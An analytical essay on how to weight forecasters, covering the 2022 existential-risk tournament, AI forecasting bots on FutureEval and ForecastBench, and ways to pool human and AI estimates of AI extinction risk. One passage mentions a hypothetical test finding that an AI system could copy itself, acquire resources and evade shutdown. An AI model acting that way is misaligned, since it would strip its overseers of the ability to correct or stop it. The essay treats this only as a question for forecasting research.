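On the state capitals quiz, people who knew that Olympia is the capital of Washington usually expected to be outnumbered. Experts who had seen a danger that others had missed should likewise have expected low forecasts from everyone else, but the proponents expected more agreement than they got. In the model behind minimal pivoting, someone who overestimates the crowd's average has also overestimated the truth. But that model assumes the crowd's private evidence is right on average, which is the point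 in dispute. Experts who have thought about a subject for years may also overestimate how many others know what they know, the mistake that makes the surprisingly popular rule fail.

The scoring may favour people with low estimates. Suppose two forecasters both assume that everyone thinks roughly as they do, and one says 10% while the other says 0.5%. The two groups' actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, so the first forecaster misses by 9.6 and 7 percentage points and the second by 0.1 and 2.5. The second looks far more perceptive, though neither knows anything about the other participants. If the organisers square the gaps in percentage points, the penalty is also lopsided, because nobody can guess below zero. Against a median of 3%, a guess of 0% is penalised by 9 squared points and a guess of 10% by 49. This would also explain how the best-scoring superforecasters could be well below their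 own group's median, since at that end of the scale a guess that is four times too low adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The superforecasters' higher scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar and the institute found that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. They point out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may know one another's opinions without knowing more about the future.

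A later survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), asked 67 specialists when computers might become conscious and how they thought the other participants would answer. Their accuracy in predicting one another's answers was mostly unrelated to their own beliefs, and may have reflected only how well they knew who was taking part. The link between intersubjective accuracy and scepticism may therefore be particular to the 2022 tournament, where most participants were sceptics.

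These scores deserve some weight, but not much. By Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's own standard, they deserve credit only if they reduce noise or bias or predict real outcomes. The evidence that they predict outcomes comes from short-range questions, and Hadshar and the institute consider it unclear whether they also do so for long-range ones.

### The questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the 3rd percentile. On these questions, an organiser therefore had good reason to invite superforecasters and experts,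 but almost no basis for weighting one group more heavily than the other.

The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Some gain was to be expected, but this was more than five times what an organiser would have gained by switching from the worst group to the best.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was probably slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. Since simple algorithms did this well, the questions were a weak test of judgement, and the tie between superforecasters and experts is weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems.

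The tie also hides errors in opposite directions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both climate and AI, which made them less accurate on climate and more accurate on AI. These were largely different experts, so it would be unfair to call this a single bias, but it is a reason not to attribute the AI results to subject knowledge alone.

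The institute also tested whether short-run accuracy was correlated with estimates of each long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. With about 169 participants, the true correlation could still be roughly 0.15 in either direction. If half of the variation in scores were luck, the correlation with underlying skill could be about 0.21. Even then, the more accurate of two participants would be the more sceptical one (or the more worried one, if the correlation ran the other way) at most 57% of the time. So an organiser can't use short-run scores to decide whose view of extinction to trust, and asking more questions of the same kind would probably not change that.

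This result also counts against the reciprocal scores. If predicting other people and predicting events drew on the same skill, the participants who predicted events well should also have leaned towards low risk, and they did not. However, 38 questions may be too few to reveal a modest link.

### Four AI milestones

The third piece of evidence favours the experts. Four of the resolved questions were about AI capabilities. Three used standard tests: MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the ratio between these probabilities.

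| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters much more so. The four outcomes are closely related. Three are tests of language models, two are tests of mathematics, and all four depend on whether such models improved faster than people expected in 2022. If the outcomes were unrelated, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts' picture of AI progress. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is between two and four. The right figure is presumably in between, and nearer the lower end.

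A selection effect may also help the experts. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so it could resolve early only if the event happened early. Forecasts of slow progress on such a question can be proved wrong at any time, but forecasts of fast progress can be proved wrong only once their dates pass. Questions that resolve in the first three years therefore favour optimists about AI. This effect is weaker for tests with a fixed date.

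Superforecasters also had some warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, run by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH. One team in the 2022 tournament cited a similar result in its written arguments. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters saw recent advances as another round of the hype that had led to disappointment before. Discounting hype is sensible for most technologies, but the four milestones show that it failed for AI.

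Being right about AI progress does not make a forecaster right about extinction. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparable transformation. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. The milestones test only views on how fast AI improves, which account for a small part of the disagreement.

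The follow-up study of 22 people reached the same conclusion. Participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The best question would be expected to close about one point of the 25-point gap. For instance, the sceptics said they would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they put the chance of that finding at 1%.

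### The case for each group

The best argument for the superforecasters starts with selection bias among the experts, since people who spend their careers on extinction risk mostly chose the subject because they thought the risk was high. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members prioritize such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been more committed to their views. The background material may also have influenced the experts' estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, close to the experts' eventual 3%. An institute employee replied that most experts already held considered views, which is a fair point, although those views may have come from the same published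 estimates.

Extinction depends partly on software, but also on whether governments respond, how wars unfold and whether anything could reach the most remote people on Earth. AI experts have no special knowledge of these other things. Superforecasters are used to starting from how often such disasters have happened before and adjusting from there.

The experts' supporters can answer that superforecasters earned their reputation on a different kind of question. IARPA excluded events it considered less than 10% likely from its tournament, so those scores can't show whether someone can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million. Estimates this small also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their median fell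 from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Karger admits that researchers don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities.

There are few past cases from which to estimate the effects of a new kind of intelligence. AI did have a record on benchmarks, where the superforecasters relied on its history of disappointed hopes and did worse than the experts. They also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million. The institute called back a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, and most didn't want to change their forecasts.

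Some skilled forecasters are also closer to the experts on AI risk. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and Peter Wildeford, three of the best performers in two years of a contest run by the writer Scott Alexander, gave higher estimates of the risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter shares their view and chose the examples, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that forecasters with good track records don't always give low estimates.

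An organiser could reasonably give AI experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. The factor of two to four supports only a modest shift, and it does not apply to experts in general. On whether powerful AI would lead to extinction, the only evidence that distinguishes the groups is the reciprocal scores, which favour the superforecasters for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The result of pooling the two medians also depends heavily on whether one averages probabilities or log-odds.

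More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Other questions cover spending on computer research, the share of adults in work and the number of pandemic emergencies. The results will show whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight, and whether those people differ from other participants in their views about the rest of the century.

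## AI forecasters against professional forecasters

The existential risk tournament had only 38 resolved questions after three years. An AI system can answer hundreds of short-run questions in a few weeks, so it can build a track record much faster than any person. Two contests, FutureEval from the forecasting site Metaculus and ForecastBench from the Forecasting Research Institute, use such questions to score AI systems against skilled people. In both, the best AI systems roughly caught up with the human benchmark in 2026.

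### How the two contests work

FutureEval is a series of tournaments for bots, programs that look up news, consult one or more language models and submit a forecast. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions in early 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots had 90 minutes to answer each question. Ten Pro Forecasters also answered 99 of the questions, which Metaculus drew at random. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their past accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss their forecasts with one another, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

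Metaculus then combines the ten Pros into one team and ten of the bots into another, using the median on yes-or-no questions. The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what happened. If the bots said 63% and the Pros 70%, the score is −10.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices or counts of riots ("dataset questions"), and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("market questions"). Superforecasters have answered only one set of questions, when 39 of them took part in July 2024. AI systems released later have answered entirely different questions.

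To compare them anyway, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price and subtracts that from the forecaster's score. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the price scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, so their adjusted score is −0.03. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them relies entirely on other models that shared questions with each.

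### The gap in FutureEval

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season that had a Pro team. The latest figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
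| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is a rough calculation from the published p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.3%. The two 2026 results cannot show whether the bots are still slightly behind or already slightly ahead, but they rule out a gap as large as in 2025.

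The Pros kept some advantages in spring. They did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numerical ones, although both samples are small. Individual Pros were also stronger than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

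Better language models and better programs around them both helped the bots. In Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, the five best bots of fall 2025 scored 5 to 11 points more per question than plain bots that only gave a model some news and a prompt. The plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good program helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

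### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected language models to match the superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, about four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

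The evidence of parity with the superforecasters is strongest for Cassi, whose test against them gave a p-value of 0.41. The xAI and Google DeepMind entries had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which do not establish a difference but are not much evidence of equality either. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI forecasters were compared with a human baseline from two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its main points are sound. The baseline is a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The company also thinks many market questions are too easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

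The institute cautions that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Alexander's 19 November review of the field, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), still cited the July result.

The objection about the baseline mostly doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season, with discussion. In a July post, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and noted that the Pros had led every season by a large margin. That margin had almost disappeared in the spring result, which Metaculus published on 2 September. The objection about the kind of question still applies, since most questions in both contests resolve within months and many concern well-documented subjects.

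### What the market questions measure

Good Judgment also raised the problem that entrants can score well by copying market prices, without adding any information. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculated that submitting the market price shown would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. In August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

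Taken alone, the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 Brier points (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040). Dominus considers it fair to leave these two results uncorrected for multiple comparisons because other people had named both forecasters beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high rank on largely the same data. The best of several hundred entries will usually have had some luck, as Aldous' simulated winners did.

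The superforecasters' index also fell without their forecasts getting worse. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI entry. The superforecasters' index then fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts date from 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed. The pool of resolved questions had become harder, which lowers everyone's index. This doesn't explain why Cassi's system moved ahead, since the conversion treats all entries alike.

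### Ten bots against all 274

FutureEval also tests whether a track record is useful for weighting bots. In summer 2026, an equally weighted team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the −0.26 scored by the ten-bot team, which was also equally weighted.

How strongly this supports using track records depends on when the ten bots earned theirs. In spring, Metaculus ranked the bots on that season's bot-only questions and scored the top ten on the 99 questions that the Pros answered. It has used this rule since early 2025, so it presumably chose the summer team the same way. The test is out of sample, but the two sets of questions ran at the same time, so an organiser combining forecasts in February would not yet have had most of the results that identified the best ten bots.

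The published rankings show that the selection found real differences between bots. Of the ten bots that Metaculus selected in spring, six were also among the ten best on the Pro questions. Ten bots picked at random from the 173 would on average have included fewer than one of those ten best. Some of this overlap reflects how reliably the bots answered questions rather than how accurately, because Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which rewards answering more questions.

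In the Good Judgment Project, people's records predicted their accuracy much less well in the next season than on other questions in the same period, and bots may show a similar drop. There is a little evidence that bots that do well in one contest also do well in another. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard of the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, as of 20 August. Three of the top five were bots. Two of them had been in the spring ten-bot team, and the third had finished sixth in the full spring tournament. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches. The Pros are a better example of selection on earlier results, though FutureEval has no group of unselected people to compare them with.

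The 274-bot team is also easy to beat. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots to compare language models, including older ones, and in spring eleven of them ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. An organiser could have dropped most of these without seeing any scores. The 12-point gain therefore shows the value of removing bad bots from an unscreened crowd, and an organiser who starts with ten sensible entries should expect a much smaller gain.

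Ranking helped little within the top group. The best bot alone scored −4.51 in spring, while teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Performance fell beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50. The top bots' average scores ranged only from 13.2 to 18.9, and each had a 95% interval about 8.5 points wide, which was too wide to establish an order among them. As with Cooke's expert panels, the track records were good enough to exclude the worst forecasters but not to rank the best, so equal weights within the selected group make sense.

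### Judging a bot without a record

A new bot has no scores, but its maker can describe how it works. Metaculus surveyed the spring entrants and received 58 responses. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with performance, at 0.42. Using any model from the GPT-5 series correlated at 0.26, and using one of Anthropic's Opus models showed no correlation. None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for 33 tests. If the 0.42 is right, choosing the bot with the more promising description would pick the better of two bots about 64% of the time, well below the 75% that justifies full weights.

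The amount of reasoning was a more dependable sign of accuracy. Metaculus ran eight language models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, with the same prompt, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one. This result would happen by luck about once in 256 tries if the eight comparisons were independent, but they are not fully independent because they used the same questions.

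A bot maker's standing and effort were poor predictors of how well the bot performed. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring. In the fall 2025 survey, the correlation between development time and score was only 0.08, although every respondent who spent more than 80 hours won some prize money.

#### Stated confidence

A bot's probability already expresses its confidence, so the organiser needs to know whether to take it at face value. Metaculus tested this by recalibrating bots' forecasts with Platt scaling, which replaces a probability p with p′ according to

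ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + c · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where past questions determine a and c. Suppose that a model's 95% forecasts come true only 85% of the time. With a at zero, c has to be 0.59, which also turns a forecast of 80% into 69%.

Recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were highly significant. The gain on yes-or-no questions was about as large as the best models' yearly improvement on ForecastBench, though the comparison is loose because the question sets differ. The bots were evidently losing a meaningful amount of accuracy by stating the wrong level of confidence.

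Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. If the bot team gives 1% to an event that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the head-to-head score for that question is −230. Over 99 questions, that lowers the average by 2.3 points, nearly twice the spring gap. In the fall 2025 survey, 38% of the winners capped their bots' forecasts at a minimum and maximum, and capping correlated with score at 0.48 among winners. De Neufville also lists overconfidence among the flaws of AI agents.

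AI forecasters can also be too cautious. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest rates. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI system at one point fell below 90%. One meeting can't show whose confidence was better judged, and regularly saying 100% would hurt a forecaster's score in the long run. Correcting overconfidence or excess caution requires resolved questions, so a new bot's confidence is difficult to use until the bot has something like a track record.

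#### Models that judge other models' forecasts

In many systems, a language model called a supervisor reads several forecasts with their reasoning and chooses the final number. Cassi's system works this way. The AIA Forecaster, which also has a supervisor, did better than a single agent in tests on two past ForecastBench rounds.

That comparison doesn't show that the supervisor can tell good reasoning from bad, because the supervisor should be compared with a plain average of the agents' forecasts. Some supervisors not only weigh arguments but can also search for the fact on which the forecasts disagree. But a fall 2025 prize winner told Metaculus that the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical. The best open-source bot of the spring season takes the median of several models' forecasts by default.

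Better research can reduce the need for a judge. In one analysis that Metaculus reviews, a supervisor had to settle large disagreements on 21% of questions when each model searched once, and on 6% when the models searched repeatedly. Peer prediction among models needs no judge, but it works less well when the models share errors.

#### How much people trust AI forecasts

AI forecasters have improved faster than people expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. AI systems matched the superforecasters' score five months after the survey was published.

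Many of those who expected an early AI win thought it would mean little, because AI has an advantage on data-heavy questions and gets many attempts to beat a fixed score. So predicting an early win doesn't necessarily reflect trust in AI. Predicting a late one may reflect doubt, and someone who expects AI to trail the best forecasters until 2033 will presumably give its forecasts too little weight today.

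An experiment with 991 people, which Metaculus cites, gives more direct evidence that people can benefit from AI advice. Participants who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. They must have given the assistant some weight, but the improvement doesn't show whether they gave it enough. Testing that would also require scoring the assistant's own forecasts and a simple average of the assistant's and the participants' forecasts.

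ForecastBench scored language models with and without access to market prices. On its index, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse.

People who review AI forecasts can make the same mistake. Good Judgment always keeps humans involved in its work for clients. A reviewer who is only as accurate as the AI system should average the two forecasts rather than replace the system's with their own.

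### Many bots, few base models

The best bots have different makers but largely use the same language models. The ten highest-placed outside makers who answered the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If that model is wrong about a situation, or its training data contains a false assumption, all the bots that rely on it are likely to err in the same direction. Bots that use the same news search service can also share errors.

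If n equally accurate forecasters each have an error variance of 1 and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. The table shows the results for two illustrative values of ρ.

| Number of forecasters | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 274 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters are barely better than two, and even 274 cannot remove the error they share. The spring results fit this pattern, with teams of two bots doing about as well as teams of ten.

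When forecasters' errors are highly correlated, adding a less accurate forecaster with different errors can improve their average more than adding another copy of the best one. Suppose ten bots each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so their average has an error variance of 0.82. An eleventh bot has a variance of 1.5, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with the others'. Selecting bots by score would exclude it. The best combination gives it 29% of the weight and lowers the variance to 0.69. Weighting all eleven bots equally still lowers it to 0.75.

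Some bot makers add models whose errors differ from those of the models they already use. The maker of the best open-source bot added xAI's Grok for this reason. In tests by the company Mantic, its best combination had four members, including a small retrained open model chosen for the same reason. Contribution scores would be a natural way to find bots with different errors, as long as the organiser does not give all the weight to the outliers.

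Market prices are another source of shared error. Of 531 sets of forecasts in Dominus' analysis, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove copying, because a good independent forecaster will often agree with a good market. But an organiser who averages ten such forecasts with the market price is mostly counting the price eleven times, so the average will be wrong when the market is.

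The superforecasters in 2024 also saw the prices, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. Entries would earn better peer scores by following the same price, which is the kind of dependence that Wang and colleagues warn about.

### When a new version replaces the old one

AI systems change quickly, so a bot's track record may come from an earlier, different version. FutureEval lets makers update their bots during a season, and even replace the language model. The organiser then has a single total score, under one name, that may combine the results of two quite different forecasters.

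Newer models are usually better, but not always. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's o3 clearly beat the other bots that Metaculus ran with the same prompt. In spring 2026 it came fourth with 8.5 points, behind GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting, which scored 11.3. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at the same setting. The intervals overlap, so GPT-5.2 may be just as good as GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1's record did not guarantee that its successor would be better.

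An unchanged model also becomes less accurate over time, because its training data falls further behind events. One study in Metaculus' review measured a 21.5% decline in accuracy on true-or-false questions over four years and an 11.3% decline on multiple-choice questions. Access to current news reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. An organiser therefore can't preserve a valid track record just by keeping an old version.

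Testing a new version on questions that have already resolved seems to be the quickest remedy, but a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them while searching, and it can't reliably disregard them. Metaculus cites a study in which models told to act as if they lacked such information had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that actually lacked it. Agreement with earlier forecasts can also mislead. Metaculus once optimised a prompt to agree with its human community's predictions. The new prompt beat the original on that measure, but averaged 2.8 points per question in the live fall 2025 tournament, compared with the original's 4.7.

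Live testing is slower, but it is still much faster for AI forecasters than for people. ForecastBench gives a new entry a preliminary ranking once 225 dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, and adds it to the main leaderboard after 50 days. Until then, the older version's score is some evidence about the new one. Like a human forecaster's rank from last season, it is a reason to move part of the way from equal weights.

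Fifty days of ordinary questions may not show how well a system does on other kinds. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is also testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what follows. This lets researchers check forecasts about what would follow from each choice, which they cannot do with real elections because those cannot be rerun.

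## Combining human and AI forecasts of AI risk

Contests on short-term questions can give AI forecasters a track record, but the most important questions about AI risk may never have an outcome to score forecasts against. The Forecasting Research Institute asks both kinds of question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

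### Which questions can supply weights

Four questions in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which report surveys from April to June 2026.

| Question | Median forecast | When the answer comes | Where weights can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a software task can AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured in human working hours? | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | Months | Track records on similar tests |
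| Will the US, UK or EU restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% in both groups | Up to four years | Track records on political questions |
| How much will Americans report losing to cybercrime in 2031? | Experts: $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if it is rapid | Five years | Forecasts for earlier years |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100? | Experts: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Too late to score anyone | Reciprocal scores, reputation, records on other subjects |

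Benchmark questions are the easiest to use, since they resolve quickly and nobody disputes the result. Questions about incidents and government action can resolve in confusing ways. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting a release, because the models had already been released. A forecaster who saw government intervention coming would have received no credit, so weights based on such questions partly reflect how carefully forecasters read the rules.

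Economic questions produce about one result a year. When a survey asks for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress, at most one of a person's two answers can be scored.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecaster of extinction was better. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.38% gave survival a probability of 99.62%, and one who put it at 3% gave survival 97%, so survival would favour the first by a factor of only 1.03. The four AI milestones favoured the experts by a factor of 2.5, even when counted as a single surprise. Matching that would take about 34 unrelated possible disasters with the same two forecasts, none of which happened.

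An organiser can still get some help from short-run records by splitting a distant question into parts. In the LEAP survey, rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If everything else counts as slow progress, the experts' figures imply a catastrophe risk of roughly 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If q is the chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is then roughly 2% + 8q percentage points, so raising q from 20% to 40% raises the risk from 3.6% to 5.2%. Forecasters' records on AI benchmarks are a reasonable basis for weighting their estimates of q, but are little help in judging the 2% and the 10%.

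*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses a similar split. Its 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They raised their estimate to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Researchers can run the test to see whether models meet that condition, but they can't check the 1.5% estimate.

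### Pooling 0.38% and 3%

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave a median 3% chance. The table shows how the pooled forecast depends on the weights.

| Weight on experts | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 55% | 1.82% | 1.19% |
| 75% | 2.35% | 1.80% |

The 55% row is for an organiser who thinks one group deserves 75% of the weight and is 60% sure that group is the experts. Such an organiser should move only a fifth of the way from equal weights to a 75% weight on the experts. That changes the forecast by about 0.12 points, while switching to the other pooling formula changes it by about 0.6.

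The appropriate formula depends on why the groups differ. If one group is right about AI and the other is wrong, and the organiser can't tell which, the chance of extinction is the plain average, 1.69%. If both groups are reading the same evidence and each misjudges the odds by some factor, the log-odds pool is more natural.

The formulas also respond differently to tiny probabilities. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the equally weighted linear pool would still be 1.50%, because the experts' 3% contributes almost all of it. The log-odds pool would fall to 0.018%. We can't tell from past scores who judges such small chances well, so it is hard to justify a pool that changes sixtyfold because of one such forecast. This is a good reason to prefer the linear pool for extinction, or at least to set a floor under the forecasts before using log-odds.

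Equal weighting can mean equal weight for each person or for each group. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered this question. Weighting each person equally, with the group medians in place of individual forecasts, puts 75% of the weight on the superforecasters and gives a linear pool of about 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 1.69%.

### An AI forecast as a third voice

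Suppose the organiser adds an AI system's forecast to those of the two human groups. The AI figures in this table are invented. In each row, the AI system mostly repeats one human group's forecast, perhaps because it learned from that group's writing. The organiser either gives each of the three forecasts a third of the weight, or splits half the weight between the AI system and the group it resembles and gives the other half to the other group.

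| Invented AI forecast | Group it repeats | Linear pool, a third each | Log-odds pool, a third each | Linear pool, shared half | Log-odds pool, shared half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Experts | 1.96% | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.03% |
| 0.5% | Superforecasters | 1.29% | 0.83% | 1.72% | 1.15% |

Counting a near-copy of a forecast as independent moves the linear pool from 1.69% to 1.96% or 1.29%, although the near-copy gives the organiser almost no new information. If the near-copy and the original share half the total weight, the pool stays close to 1.69%.

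An AI system may copy the experts only in part. Suppose that the forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters and the AI system are equally accurate, that the AI system's errors have a correlation of ρ with the experts', and that the superforecasters' errors are independent of both. The best weight on the superforecasters is then (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ), and the other two split the rest equally. This weight is a third when ρ is 0, 47% when ρ is 0.8, and a half when ρ is 1, so an AI system that largely repeats the experts should get nearly the same weight as one that copies them outright.

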